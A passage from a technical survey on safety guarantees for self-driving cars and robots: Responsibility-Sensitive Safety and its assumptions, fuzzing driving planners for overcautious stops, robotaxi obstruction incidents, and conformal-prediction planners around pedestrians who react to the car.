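Here *v* is the follower's speed, *u* is the leader's speed and *ρ* is the response time. The follower accelerates by at most *a* while it responds and then brakes by at least *b*. The leader brakes by at most *B*. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s before it brakes, then needs another 55.1 m to stop, for a total of 65.4 m. The leader stops in 25 m. The follower must therefore stay at least 40.4 m behind, close to the 40 m that the two-second rule gives at this speed.

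Comparing the stopping points is enough because the formula assumes that the leader can brake harder than the follower. After the two cars reach the same speed, the leader is slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Each number in the formula is an assumption, and the distance changes considerably with some of them.

| Assumption changed | Distance required at 20 m/s |
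|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The follower responds in 0.3 seconds | 34.1 m |
| The follower can brake only at 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| The leader can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The leader can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

If the follower assumes 8 m/s² and the leader brakes at 10, the follower's planned gap is 5 m too short. In the worst case, it hits the stationary leader at 6.3 m/s, or about 23 km/h. But a follower that held its speed while it responded, instead of accelerating as the formula allows, would stop about 40 cm behind the leader. One that did accelerate but then braked at slightly more than 4.4 m/s² instead of 4 would also avoid the crash, with less room. Violating one assumption therefore causes a crash only if the rest of the situation is also close to the worst case.

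RSS also specifies a *proper response* for when the distance stops being safe. During the response time, the follower may accelerate by at most *a*. It must then brake by at least *b* until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the distance is still unsafe, it must stay stopped.

The proof that this works is by induction. A collision can happen only after the distance has become unsafe. At the moment it becomes unsafe, the follower still has just enough room for the proper response, which by definition avoids a collision. The episode ends with a safe distance or a stationary follower, and the same argument applies to the next one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof for cars that follow one another and describes a translation of the model into Python code that preserves the proof.

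The car can apply the rule to each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. This keeps the calculation short in heavy traffic, but it depends on choosing rules that don't conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, that rule could contradict the duty to brake for the car ahead.

### No collision and no blame

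On a single lane, a car that starts at a safe distance and always responds properly is guaranteed never to hit the car ahead, as long as the car ahead never brakes harder than *B* and never drives backwards. The guarantee also requires the following car's sensors, response time and brakes to perform as assumed. For a road with several parallel lanes, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if all cars follow the rules at all times, which they call "utopia".

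The promise is weaker for a car that follows the rules among cars that break them. It may be in a collision, but it will not have caused one, as RSS defines cause. Suppose a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. RSS lets the car assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it need not slow down. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, the car must brake. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop and is hit, the car is not responsible under RSS, even though a car that had slowed down as a precaution might have stopped in time to avoid the injury.

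Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the arrangement as a contract. The proof of safety assumes that other vehicles act responsibly, and in return each car must act responsibly so that others can rely on it when they plan. Hasuo treats safety and responsibility as separate requirements and admits that only safety has a rigorous proof, because the five rules are informal. He also argues that the rules could assign liability for an accident to whoever broke them, and so reduce the legal uncertainty that manufacturers face. The proof does not bind courts, however. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves call RSS one interpretation of the duty of care, and they note that the meaning of reasonable care changes with social norms and legal precedent.

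A guarantee for the whole vehicle would need a proved rule for every driving situation and a proof that a sophisticated controller always obeys the rules. Hasuo considers both very hard and recommends using RSS as a kind of run-time monitor. The sophisticated controller drives the car as long as a safe-distance condition holds. When the condition is about to fail, a simple controller takes over and carries out the proper response. The sophisticated controller then needs no proof, but the car depends on it alone in situations that no rule covers.

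### Choosing the numbers

The follower cannot inspect the leader's brakes, so it has to guess *B*. A higher value keeps the follower safe behind more drivers but requires a longer gap, and an infinite value would force it to treat every car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that this would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the parameters, since these determine what every driver may assume about the others.

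Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, show how hard that would be. (Intel, which was developing RSS with Mobileye, paid for the study and employed Weast.) Better tyres, upgraded brakes or a driver who presses the pedal harder can make the leader stop faster than expected, and worn or overheated brakes can make the follower stop more slowly. The leader may also brake on a cleared tyre track in the snow while the follower's wheels are on ice just beside it.

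They calculated the distance for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with different braking abilities. It ranges from 1.4 m, for a follower with excellent brakes behind a leader with very poor ones, to 727 m, for a follower on ice behind a leader with unlimited grip. A fixed distance long enough for the icy case would be far too long for a dry road, where they calculated about 40 m for two cars with good brakes.

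Koopman and colleagues also found collisions that the original formula misses. If the follower has better brakes than the leader, the cars may collide while braking even though the follower's calculated stopping point is behind the leader's. Suppose a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² comes up behind a car at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s², and both start braking at once. The formula compares stopping distances of 56.25 and 50 m and requires a gap of 6.25 m. But the faster car gains 12.5 m on the slower one before their speeds match, so the gap must be twice what the formula requires. The original proof is still valid because it assumes that the leader can brake harder, but somebody could easily apply the formula where that assumption is false. Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation for this case.

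Koopman and colleagues address the problem of parameters by dividing a car's operating conditions into many small sets, such as flat dry highway at about 55 miles an hour, or a steep road with patches of ice. Within each set, RSS gives a proof with limits suited to those conditions. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified the right set, which it can estimate from evidence such as the temperature, a map or a wet bridge ahead. Where children may be nearby, the car would slow to a crawl if a ball rolled into the street. They had not yet worked out the mathematics for choosing between the sets.

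This makes caution less of a hindrance, but if the planner picks the wrong set of assumptions, its proof is still valid but doesn't apply to the road it is on. Anyone can also produce the cues on purpose. A car that slows down for every ball will slow down for one thrown to make it do so. Other researchers replace limits set in advance with prediction regions learned from recorded traffic, which rely on their own assumptions.

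### Cut-ins and deliberate collisions

A driver who cuts in can eliminate the safe distance faster than the follower can restore it. RSS therefore tracks sideways distance as well as distance along the road. A situation is dangerous only when both are unsafe, and whichever became unsafe last determines how the cars must respond. When a car drifts into the lane just ahead of another, the distance along the road is already too short, so the sideways distance becomes unsafe last. The car cutting in must then stop moving sideways, and it is responsible for what follows if it doesn't.

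The other car still has to try to avoid a crash. RSS predicts that the offender will keep moving as it is now, and requires an *evasive manoeuvre* if one would prevent a collision without breaking the rules towards anyone else. Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, and the offender cuts in 15 m ahead and brakes at 8 m/s². A follower that holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s² hits the offender while going about 11 m/s faster. If it brakes at 8 m/s² instead, it stops with 5 m to spare, but it would still hit the offender if the initial gap were less than 10 m.

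So the extra effort helps against a careless driver, and often against a malicious one. But it assumes that the offender will go on as before, and somebody who wants a collision can wait for the evasive manoeuvre and steer into it. The only protection RSS offers against this is a clear record of who broke which rule, which may deter a driver who hopes to blame the self-driving car but not one who doesn't care about blame.

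Koopman and colleagues list cut-ins among the events that violate the assumptions of the following-distance rule. They also mention the opposite case, in which the leader swerves aside and reveals a much slower car. Either can happen without anyone intending harm. If the revealed car is stationary and just beyond the leader, the follower in the earlier example has little more than 40 m to stop and may need 65 m.

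Cutting in can also delay a car without damaging it. If another car cuts in 15 m ahead but keeps its speed of 20 m/s, a follower that responds after half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² has to slow to about 15.6 m/s before the distance is safe again. A 40 m gap encourages other drivers to cut in, and each one who does slows the car down again. Hasuo reports several efforts to make the rules less conservative, such as letting the car swerve as well as brake, which shortens the distance it needs.

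### A standard for assumptions

IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers a set of driving scenarios. For each, it defines the minimum assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable behavior" of other road users that a safety model for automated driving must take into account. Developers therefore have to consider how hard the car ahead may brake, whether they use RSS or another model. In an introduction to the standard's applications, IEEE argues that formal models make a car's decisions more transparent because engineers can verify them.

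Assumptions can be false even when they are agreed on. According to IEEE's *WG*, the web page of the working group behind the standard, the standard does not cover errors of prediction and perception, and it does not guarantee the overall system's safety in all scenarios. "Reasonably foreseeable" is also a narrower category than "possible". It suits careless or hurried drivers better than an adversary, who may look for behaviour that nobody foresaw.

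Since 2022, the working group has extended the standard in two directions. One extension is a recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, which IEEE (2024) describes as guidance on finding values for the assumptions in a given context, updating them as a scenario unfolds, and checking them against the output of the safety model. Koopman and colleagues raised the problem of choosing these values, and the guidance treats it as a continuing task for engineers.

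The working group has also prepared an amendment that would add scenarios and types of road user to the original set (IEEE, 2024). IEEE has since listed it as an approved draft, 2846a-2025. The added scenarios would give developers an agreed assumption to start from in more situations.

### Making a cautious planner stop

The RSS theorem is what reactive synthesis calls a safety property. It includes no liveness property, such as "the car eventually arrives", so a car that never leaves the parking lot obeys every rule of RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aimed for a driving style that was useful as well as safe, but their proof doesn't cover usefulness. An adversary can exploit this by giving the car reasons to stop.

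Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, call the result *semantic denial of service*. An ordinary denial-of-service attack overwhelms a computer with network traffic. Here the software runs normally but makes an overcautious driving decision instead of a normal one, so the car fails to complete its journey or completes it badly. It may brake sharply, stop permanently, or give up a turn or lane change it needs to make.

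The attacker in their study cannot touch the car's software or deceive its sensors. They can only put ordinary things near the road, such as boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians or other vehicles, all of which must obey traffic rules. Standing in front of the car doesn't count as an attack, because a planner should stop for that. The study looks for cases in which the planner stops although the road is clear.

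Wan and colleagues define *planning invariants* to identify such cases automatically. Each invariant has a driving scenario, constraints on nearby objects, and a decision that the planner should keep to while the constraints hold. For example, a car following a lane should keep driving if every nearby object is stationary and outside the lane. They derived the constraints from common driving norms and chose them conservatively, so that a planner that departed from the decision would clearly be making a mistake.

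Their program, PlanFuzz, searches for violations by a process modelled on evolution. It scatters objects around the car at random and moves any that break the constraints to the nearest position that satisfies them. It then runs the planner and checks whether the invariant holds. If it does, the program keeps the arrangements that came closest to a violation, varies and recombines them, and tries again.

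It is hard to tell which arrangements of objects came close to stopping the car, because the planner's decision usually stays the same until it suddenly changes. Suppose a lane is 3 m wide, the car is 2 m wide, and the planner must keep 60 cm between the car and any object. Two objects just outside the lane, one on each side, leave 1.8 m, so the planner treats an empty lane as blocked. If one of the objects is a little further away, the car drives on, and the decision alone doesn't show how close it came to stopping. PlanFuzz therefore uses the planner's code to measure how far the execution was from the instruction to stop. This measure includes the difference between the two numbers in a comparison such as "is the remaining width less than the width of the car?" That difference shrinks as an object moves closer, so the search can follow it.

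Wan and colleagues tested the planners in two versions of Baidu's Apollo and one version of Autoware, both open-source driving systems, using 40 simulated drives in eight scenarios. PlanFuzz found nine vulnerabilities, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by making it stop permanently. The ninth caused an emergency stop.

Three of the nine flaws occurred while the car was following a lane, and objects or vehicles outside the lane triggered them. Another three occurred at intersections, where the planner waited for pedestrians who were standing still or leaving, or for parked bicycles that it mistook for traffic. In the last three, the planner gave up a lane change, or refused to pass an obstacle using the oncoming lane, because of vehicles or objects that were not in its way. One of the nine was probably a programming error.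 The other eight came from margins that were too wide or from overcautious judgements about what others would do.

PlanFuzz needed 46 seconds on average to find each vulnerability. It took about 4.5 times as long without the distance measure and 3.6 times as long without the step that enforces the constraints. A general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours. These comparisons started from situations in which PlanFuzz had already succeeded, which favours it somewhat but is unlikely to explain why the general-purpose tool found nothing.

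The evidence that the attacks would work on a road is thinner. Wan and colleagues reproduced three of them in a simulator with the complete driving system running. In one, the car was still waiting after 30 minutes on a clear road, and they confirmed from the code that it would wait forever. For a physical test, they drove a car by hand through a marked lane in a parking lot and fed the recorded sensor data to Autoware, whose planner produced a stop decision in every frame. They did not test any commercial robotaxi. Both systems they tested relied on rules written by programmers, so the results don't show how a planner trained on driving data would behave. PlanFuzz also can't prove that a planner has no such weaknesses, because it may miss some.

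A software patch can fix the programming error. Narrowing the margins could address the other eight, but Wan and colleagues warn that developers may have chosen the current margins for good reason. They suggest margins that vary with speed, since a slower car needs less room. In the example above, a car that accepted 40 cm at walking pace could creep between the two objects, which would turn a permanent stop into a short delay. They also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements of objects, but they tested neither idea.

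### People who block robotaxis

People have obstructed self-driving taxis without any knowledge of the software. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco attacked a car carrying three passengers and operated by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company. According to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), citing the New York Times, he punched the windows for six minutes and screamed at the passengers for "giving money to a robot". They called Waymo's support line, where staff told them to stay in the car and did not take control of it remotely. The passengers could not drive it themselves. The car left after a crowd of onlookers distracted the man and he stepped far enough away.

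One of the passengers, Doug Fulop, has since stopped using Waymo at night. He told the newspaper that being trapped "can't be the policy". In Los Angeles, five people on electric bicycles surrounded another passenger's Waymo, banged on the windows and tried to open the doors. But he felt safer than he would have in an ordinary taxi, because the car's cameras were recording and a frightened human driver might have pressed him to hand over his wallet or phone.

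In May 2026, residents of Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in Atlanta, were complaining about empty Waymos. As many as 50 had driven in and out of the street within an hour one morning, and the company had not answered the complaints. Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back* reports that residents put a children's plastic road sign at the entrance to keep the cars away. Eight cars got stuck trying to turn round. Waymo apologised and said that it had corrected the routing with its fleet partner, but did not explain the cause. Its response addressed the traffic but not how the cars had reacted to the toy sign.

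People who block a robotaxi are sometimes right to do so. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were slowing traffic on a Bay Area freeway to clear debris when a driverless Waymo tried to pass them. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that several officers used their vehicles to stop it, and that it then stayed behind with the other traffic. A car that had learned to force its way past anyone blocking it would have been more dangerous in this situation.

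These press reports show that an attacker, an annoyed neighbour and a police officer can all obstruct a robotaxi in the same way, and that a planner that reacts only to positions and speeds cannot tell them apart. The reports cannot show how often people obstruct robotaxis, because incidents with video get most of the attention.

### Avoiding harm and finishing the journey

Stopping when in doubt can be unsafe because other people may need the road. In March 2026, a Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger stopped across a street in Austin and blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting. The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian* reports that a police officer spoke to the company through the car's speakers and got it to move the car to a nearby garage within minutes. Nobody had planned this obstruction, but Wan and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose the place, for example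 the road in front of a fire station.

Wider margins prevent collisions because they cover more of what other people might do, but for the same reason they give an adversary more ways to stop the car. In the 3 m lane, a planner that keeps 40 cm from other objects has 2.2 m left between two boxes at the edges of the lane, and drives on. At 60 cm, it stops for boxes up to 10 cm outside the lane, and at 1 m, for boxes up to half a metre outside. The wider margins also protect the car against a box that the wind might blow into its path.

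There is less room to compromise with people. RSS assumes that a pedestrian standing still in a residential street may set off at any moment in any direction. With the example parameters from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car must be able to stop at least 50 cm away. A stationary car that is already too close must not start, whether the person is a child in the road or the man punching its windows, so anyone can hold it there by staying where they are.

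SFist asks whether the car in San Francisco should have tried to get away even at the risk of hitting the attacker. RSS would not allow this, because it forbids evasive manoeuvres that cause another accident. A human driver might take the risk, and that possibility helps deter people from stepping in front of ordinary taxis. The planner in the five-state example beat its adversary by choosing at random, but random choice would deter people here only if the car sometimes drove at them.

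An operator can, however, make obstruction less worthwhile. The adversary in the hospital corridor had no reason to block a route when blocking took more effort than it was worth. Cameras and prosecution make obstruction riskier without making the car more aggressive. The operator can also limit what the obstruction achieves, by planning routes that leave the car a second way out, or by having staff who can recognise an attack, call the police and guide the car backwards if the road behind it is clear. Remote help does not always work, though. Wan and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a Waymo got stuck beside traffic cones that were not blocking its way. It called for remote assistance twice, which made matters worse, and a roadside crew had to retrieve it.

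## Statistical safety guarantees around people who react to the car

In RSS, engineers and regulators decide how hard the car ahead may brake. A planner can instead take its limits from recordings of how people have moved. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, uses a record of past prediction errors to calculate a region that should contain the next pedestrian with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any predictor and needs no theory of what pedestrians want. But it assumes that future pedestrians will behave like the recorded ones, and a change in how the car drives may change how they behave.

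### From past errors to a safe distance

Suppose a program predicts a pedestrian's path over the next five seconds. An engineer records 99 runs in which a car drives past a pedestrian, and gives each run an *error score*, the largest distance at any moment between the predicted and actual positions. These scores are the *calibration data*. If the engineer accepts a 10% chance that the pedestrian leaves the region around the predicted position, the region's radius is the 90th smallest score.

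The next run brings the total to 100. If the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. So it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and therefore no larger than the radius. With *N* calibration runs and a permitted error *α*, the engineer uses the score with rank (*N* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, as the cut-off, which statisticians call a *quantile*.

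The planner then treats the pedestrian as a disc of that radius that moves along the predicted path. Suppose the radius is 1.2 m and the car must stay at least 0.8 m from the pedestrian. The planner keeps the car at least 2 m from the predicted position at every moment, so if the pedestrian is 1.2 m closer to the car than predicted, they are still at least 0.8 m apart. Because the score records the worst moment of a run, the 90% applies to the whole run and not to each moment separately.

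The guarantee holds even with a poor predictor, but the larger prediction errors increase the radius, so the car takes a wider path. A very small permitted error rate requires many calibration runs, because the method can't rule out events too rare to appear in its data. A rate of one in a million would require at least 999,999 runs.

These guarantees assume that people's behaviour is exchangeable across runs. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this assumption. Runs from quiet weekday mornings are not exchangeable with a run on the night of a street festival.

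### When the plan changes the pedestrian

The car's own behavior can also violate exchangeability. Suppose that in the calibration runs the car passed pedestrians slowly and at a distance, so they hardly reacted and the prediction errors were small. The planner then lets the car drive faster and pass closer. Pedestrians hesitate or step aside, and they leave the prediction region more often than expected from the calibration data.

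Recording new runs with the faster car is not enough, because those runs produce a different radius, which leads to a different plan, and the runs no longer match it. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. They solve it by limiting how much the plan changes from one round to the next and adding a margin for the pedestrian's possible reaction.

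Their planner works in episodes. It starts with a radius large enough to be safe, which the engineer has to know in advance. In each episode, it computes a policy for the current radius, uses that policy in many runs, and calculates a new quantile from the errors. A policy here is a fixed sequence of control inputs, such as velocities, which the car does not revise during the run. Before the planner adopts a new policy, it enlarges the quantile:

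new radius ≥ quantile + sensitivity × policy change

The policy change is the largest difference between the old and new control inputs at any one time. The sensitivity is an upper bound on how far a pedestrian's path could shift per unit of that change, if their intentions and the random influences on them stayed the same. If the path shifts by at most 20 cm, the error score rises by at most 20 cm.

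For example, suppose the latest quantile is 1.2 m, the sensitivity is 0.5 m for each 1 m/s of policy change, and the new policy differs from the old one by 0.4 m/s. The margin is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 m, so the new radius is 1.4 m.

The planner has to choose the radius before it can compute the policy, but the margin depends on the policy. One solution is to try different radii, compute a plan for each, and pick the smallest that satisfies the inequality. This is slow if each plan takes long to compute. The faster solution assumes a limit on how much the policy changes for each metre of radius. Multiplying that limit by the sensitivity gives a number κ, which bounds how far the pedestrian's path can shift for each metre by which the planner changes its radius. If *r* is the old radius and *q* the latest quantile, the new radius is

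The value is (*q* + κ*r*) / (1 + κ) if *q* is at most *r*, and (*q* − κ*r*) / (1 − κ) if *q* is larger.

In the example, suppose the old radius was 2.2 m and the policy changes by at most 0.5 m/s per metre of radius. Then κ is 0.25, and the new radius is (1.2 + 0.55) / 1.25 = 1.4 m, as before. If the quantile stays at 1.2 m, the radius falls to 1.24 m in the next episode and to 1.21 m in the one after.

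### What the proof promises

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove a guarantee for every episode, whether or not the radius ever settles. If the sensitivity bound is correct and the planner finds a policy for the new radius, then with 95% confidence, at least 90% of runs under the new policy will be safe. Both percentages are adjustable. The confidence level is needed because the calibration runs, whether 99 or 1,000, may by chance contain unusually predictable pedestrians. To allow for this, the planner uses a stricter quantile, the 939th smallest of 1,000 scores instead of the 901st. At these settings it needs at least 150 runs, and with exactly 150 the radius is the largest error in those runs.

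The 95% applies to each calibration separately, so over 20 episodes the chance that every calibration is sound could be as low as 36%. Even a sound calibration allows one run in ten to be unsafe, which is far too many for a public road.

Convergence requires more than safety does. There must be a stable radius, one that matches the errors under the resulting policy, so that the planner would leave that policy unchanged. The errors must also change smoothly with the radius, and κ must be below 1/3. In the worst case, each update multiplies the distance from the stable radius by 2κ/(1 − κ), which is 0.67 for κ = 0.25 but 3 for κ = 0.6. Calibration errors keep the radius from settling exactly. With κ = 0.25, if each quantile may be wrong by 5 cm, the proof guarantees that the radius will eventually be within 20 cm of the stable value.

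The sensitivity is the hardest number to obtain. The paper derives a general formula for it, but the result grows quickly with the length of the run because each step can magnify differences from the one before. For the pedestrian in the paper's simulation, the formula gives about 190 m for each 1 m/s of policy change, even if the car never comes closer than 0.8 m. A change of 0.01 m/s would then add 1.9 m to the radius. A practical planner needs a much lower figure. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow the sensitivity to be estimated from data, but their proofs assume a valid bound, and an estimate can be too low.

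### A simulated pedestrian and five quadcopters

In the first experiment, a simulated pedestrian walked at 0.5 m/s and moved away when the car came near. The predictor ignored this reaction by design. Each episode had 1,000 runs. With the added margin, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78 m. The cost, which mainly measured how far from its goal the car finished, fell and then levelled off. The pedestrian stayed inside the region in at least the required 90% of runs, and the car met its 90% target for keeping its distance.

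The alternatives did worse on coverage. With a planner that recalibrated in each episode but left out the margin, the pedestrian stayed inside the region in almost no runs during the early episodes. Coverage recovered once the radius stabilized. Two planners that calibrated only once used a radius of about 0.54 m. They had lower costs than the planners with the margin, but their coverage also fell to nearly zero.

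The experiment shows that the usual guarantee fails when people react, but it is weaker evidence that the failure would cause collisions, because a pedestrian can leave the region without being hit. The pedestrian in this experiment reacted only by moving away from the car, so the errors that ruined the coverage tended to increase the distance between pedestrian and car. A pedestrian who froze or ran across the road would have been a harder test.

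In the second experiment, one quadcopter flew among five others. The radius began at 8 m, fell to 3.82 m after the first update and reached 1.02 m by the fifth. A score for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. The predicted regions kept more than 90% coverage, and no run was unsafe. The planners without the margin, or with only one calibration, made less progress but were equally safe. The other five quadcopters had been trained together to avoid collisions, and they kept out of the way whichever method the planner used.

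This test used κ = 0.6, so the convergence proof did not apply, although the radius settled anyway. The formal guarantee is also weaker because the planner calibrated a separate radius for each of the five quadcopters and used the largest, which ensures 90% coverage for each quadcopter separately. If the quadcopters left their regions in different runs, all five might be inside together in only half the runs. Scoring each run by its worst error across all five would avoid this.

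### Recalibrating until the behaviour settles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, address the same problem without adding a margin for the next change. Their planner records some runs, recalibrates, moves most of the way to the new radius, and repeats this until the radius nearly stops changing. They prove that the process converges if it is a *contraction*, meaning that each round of calibration and planning shrinks any difference between two patterns of behaviour. At the stable point, new runs match the calibration data again, so the ordinary guarantee holds. Until then, the planner has no guarantee for its next policy.

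The table shows results for their basic method with two simulated vehicles, only one of which used conformal prediction. The permitted error was 15%. A run was successful if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Round | Collisions | Positions outside the region | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no region) | 42.5% | – | 57.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 16.6% | 90.5% |
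| 3 | 2.5% | 12.3% | 93.5% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |

In round 1 the vehicle was too cautious, and in round 2 it overcorrected and exceeded the permitted error. The process also starts with no safety region, so the early rounds should be run in a simulator. The planner of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues starts cautious and becomes less so, which means it could conceivably learn on a real road.

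Binny and Dixit compared this with a planner that calibrated once, using the same total number of runs. With two vehicles, only 0.3% of positions fell outside its regions. None of its runs ended in a collision, but some ended in deadlock, and 90.5% succeeded. With three vehicles and a permitted error of 10%, 40.4% of positions fell outside the regions. Other vehicles' reactions can therefore make an old calibration either too cautious or not cautious enough.

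Three vehicles were also harder for the repeated method. Its basic version ended with 11% of positions outside the regions and 87.5% of runs successful, slightly fewer than with the single calibration. When Binny and Dixit let it run longer, the regions started to change again, which suggests that the point where they had settled was not stable in practice. A version that also retrained the predictor in every round did much better, with 7.1% of positions outside the regions, no collisions and 97% of runs successful.

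### Changed conditions and teams of robots

People may also behave differently for reasons unrelated to the car, such as changes in traffic density, visibility or social norms. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) addresses these changes. Its planner measures an observable quantity that varies with the conditions, and a generative model produces artificial prediction errors for those conditions. The planner calibrates on the artificial errors and adds a margin for the difference between them and real ones.

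The guarantee covers a whole run under the new conditions if the difference stays within an estimated bound and the planner finds a feasible plan at every step. For conditions missing from the data, the planner estimates the bound from the most similar known conditions, which may be misleading. Rahaman and colleagues leave reactions to the planner's own behaviour to future work.

The tests used a simulated two-lane corridor with two other agents and ten sets of conditions, five of which the generative model had not seen in training. With the margin, the planner was almost always safe and kept its 90% coverage in all ten. Planners that relied on old data, or on artificial data without a margin, had more violations, especially if they could not replan during the run. Generating the artificial errors raised computing time from 42 milliseconds per step for planning alone to somewhat under half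 a second. Each simulated step lasted only an eighth of a second, so a real vehicle might need faster hardware.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) also deals with changes that the planner causes, but in teams of cooperating robots. When one type of robot becomes more cautious, the whole team moves differently, and the errors of every other type may change. Because the robots in a mission influence one another, their errors are not independent, so the method gives each mission a single score for each type of robot. If the owner requires four robots out of five to stay within their limits, the score is the fourth smallest of the five errors. The robots compute the quantiles of these scores by exchanging messages with their neighbours, without a central computer.

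As in the episodic method, the robots then add a margin based on a sensitivity bound. The guarantee holds after every update, and if no acceptable margins exist, the team returns to its cautious initial ones. Calculating the quantile's rank exactly also reduces the data required. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the minimum is 29 missions instead of the 150 runs in the earlier method.

Cherenson and Panagou's tests give better evidence that the added margin matters. When simulated ground and air vehicles had to keep formation around obstacles, coverage with the margin stayed above 90%. Without it, coverage fell below the target after the first update and more robots hit obstacles. In another test, six drones carried a load together. Cherenson and Panagou could calculate the sensitivity from the equations that governed the drones, and every simulated change stayed below the calculated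 limit, but nobody has such equations for pedestrians.

Other planners adjust their regions as they operate. Rahaman and colleagues object that these *adaptive* methods guarantee coverage only on average over time. If a planner averages 90% coverage over 1,000 runs, all 100 misses could fall on consecutive runs, or on the runs that matter most.

| Approach | Cause of the changed behaviour | When the guarantee holds |
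|---|---|---|
| Margin added in each episode | The planner's new policy | In every episode, if the sensitivity bound is correct and a plan exists |
| Repeated recalibration | The planner's new policy | After convergence to a stable point |
| Artificial data for new conditions | Traffic, visibility, social norms | Throughout a run, if the shift stays within the estimated bound and a plan exists at every step |
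| Distributed margins | New margins within a robot team | After every update, if the sensitivity bounds are correct |
| Adaptive methods | Changes during operation | On average over a long period |

### What "adversarially robust" covers

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a statistical tool called "adversarially robust conformal prediction", which protects a prediction against any disturbance up to a fixed size. In their planner, the disturbance is the pedestrian's response to a new policy, and the guarantee covers even a hostile response within that size. In the example with the 1.4 m radius, a person who shifted an otherwise typical path by 0.2 m in the worst possible direction could not bring coverage below 90%. The theorem does not cover larger shifts, even if they are not hostile.

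An adversary could walk normally throughout the calibration runs and then step 2 m towards the car. The car keeps 2.2 m from the predicted position, so the adversary can get within 20 cm of it. The margin gives no protection, because its size depends only on how much the planner changes its own policy, and it is zero if the car goes on driving as before. As with the hospital adversary who waits for the emergency delivery, a longer record of good behaviour would not help.

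A run-time monitor could return the planner to its large initial radius after three misses in a row, which would happen by chance at most once in 1,000 sets of three independent runs. But the initial radius also depends on an assumption about how people behave.

The guarantee weakens less if only a few pedestrians are hostile and the car meets them at random. Suppose 5% of pedestrians turn hostile after calibration and the rest behave as before. Coverage is still at least 0.95 × 90%, or 85.5%. An engineer who expected this could permit a 5% error instead of 10%, which would restore the 90%. If more than 10% turned hostile, no radius based on the old data could guarantee 90% coverage. The calculation also does not apply to a car that somebody has singled out, because that car does not meet its attacker at random.

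A person who reacts more sharply than the bound allows can prevent the planner from settling on a radius. Suppose the true sensitivity in the example is 2 instead of 0.5. When the planner reduces its radius from 2.2 m to 1.4 m, its policy changes by 0.4 m/s and the quantile rises by 0.8 m, from 1.2 m to 2 m, so the region is far too small. After the next calibration, the formula returns the radius to (2 − 0.35) / 0.75 = 2.2 m. The pedestrian calms down, the quantile falls to 1.2 m, and the planner chooses 1.4 m again, so the region would be too small in every second episode.

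Pedestrians who aren't hostile can also break the smoothness assumption, and probably do so more often than adversaries. A neutral pedestrian may wait at the kerb if a car is doing 10 m/s and cross if it is doing 9.9, so a tiny change in policy could move the pedestrian by several metres, which is more than any useful sensitivity bound would allow.

An adversary can also misbehave during calibration. With 99 runs and a 10% permitted error, it is enough for somebody to lunge 5 m off the predicted path in ten runs to raise the radius to 5 m. The car would then have to stay 5.8 m from everyone's predicted position, and it might not find a way down an ordinary street.

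## Poker programs that exploit a model of the opponent and limit the loss if it is wrong

A pedestrian who walks normally during calibration and lunges later can defeat a planner that relies on past errors, because nothing limits how far the pedestrian can depart from past behavior. In a two-player card game such as poker, the rules specify every move an opponent can make, and one player wins exactly what the other loses. A program can therefore calculate in advance how much it could lose if its model of the opponent is wrong. Researchers have used such calculations to build programs that exploit an opponent's weaknesses while limiting the possible loss.

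### Rock-paper-scissors

A game is *zero-sum* if the players' gains and losses always add up to zero. In rock-paper-scissors, the winner of a round gains 1 and the loser loses 1. A player who picks each move at random, with equal probability, breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. If both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium. The average result in equilibrium is the *value* of the game, which is zero here. In any two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value on average.

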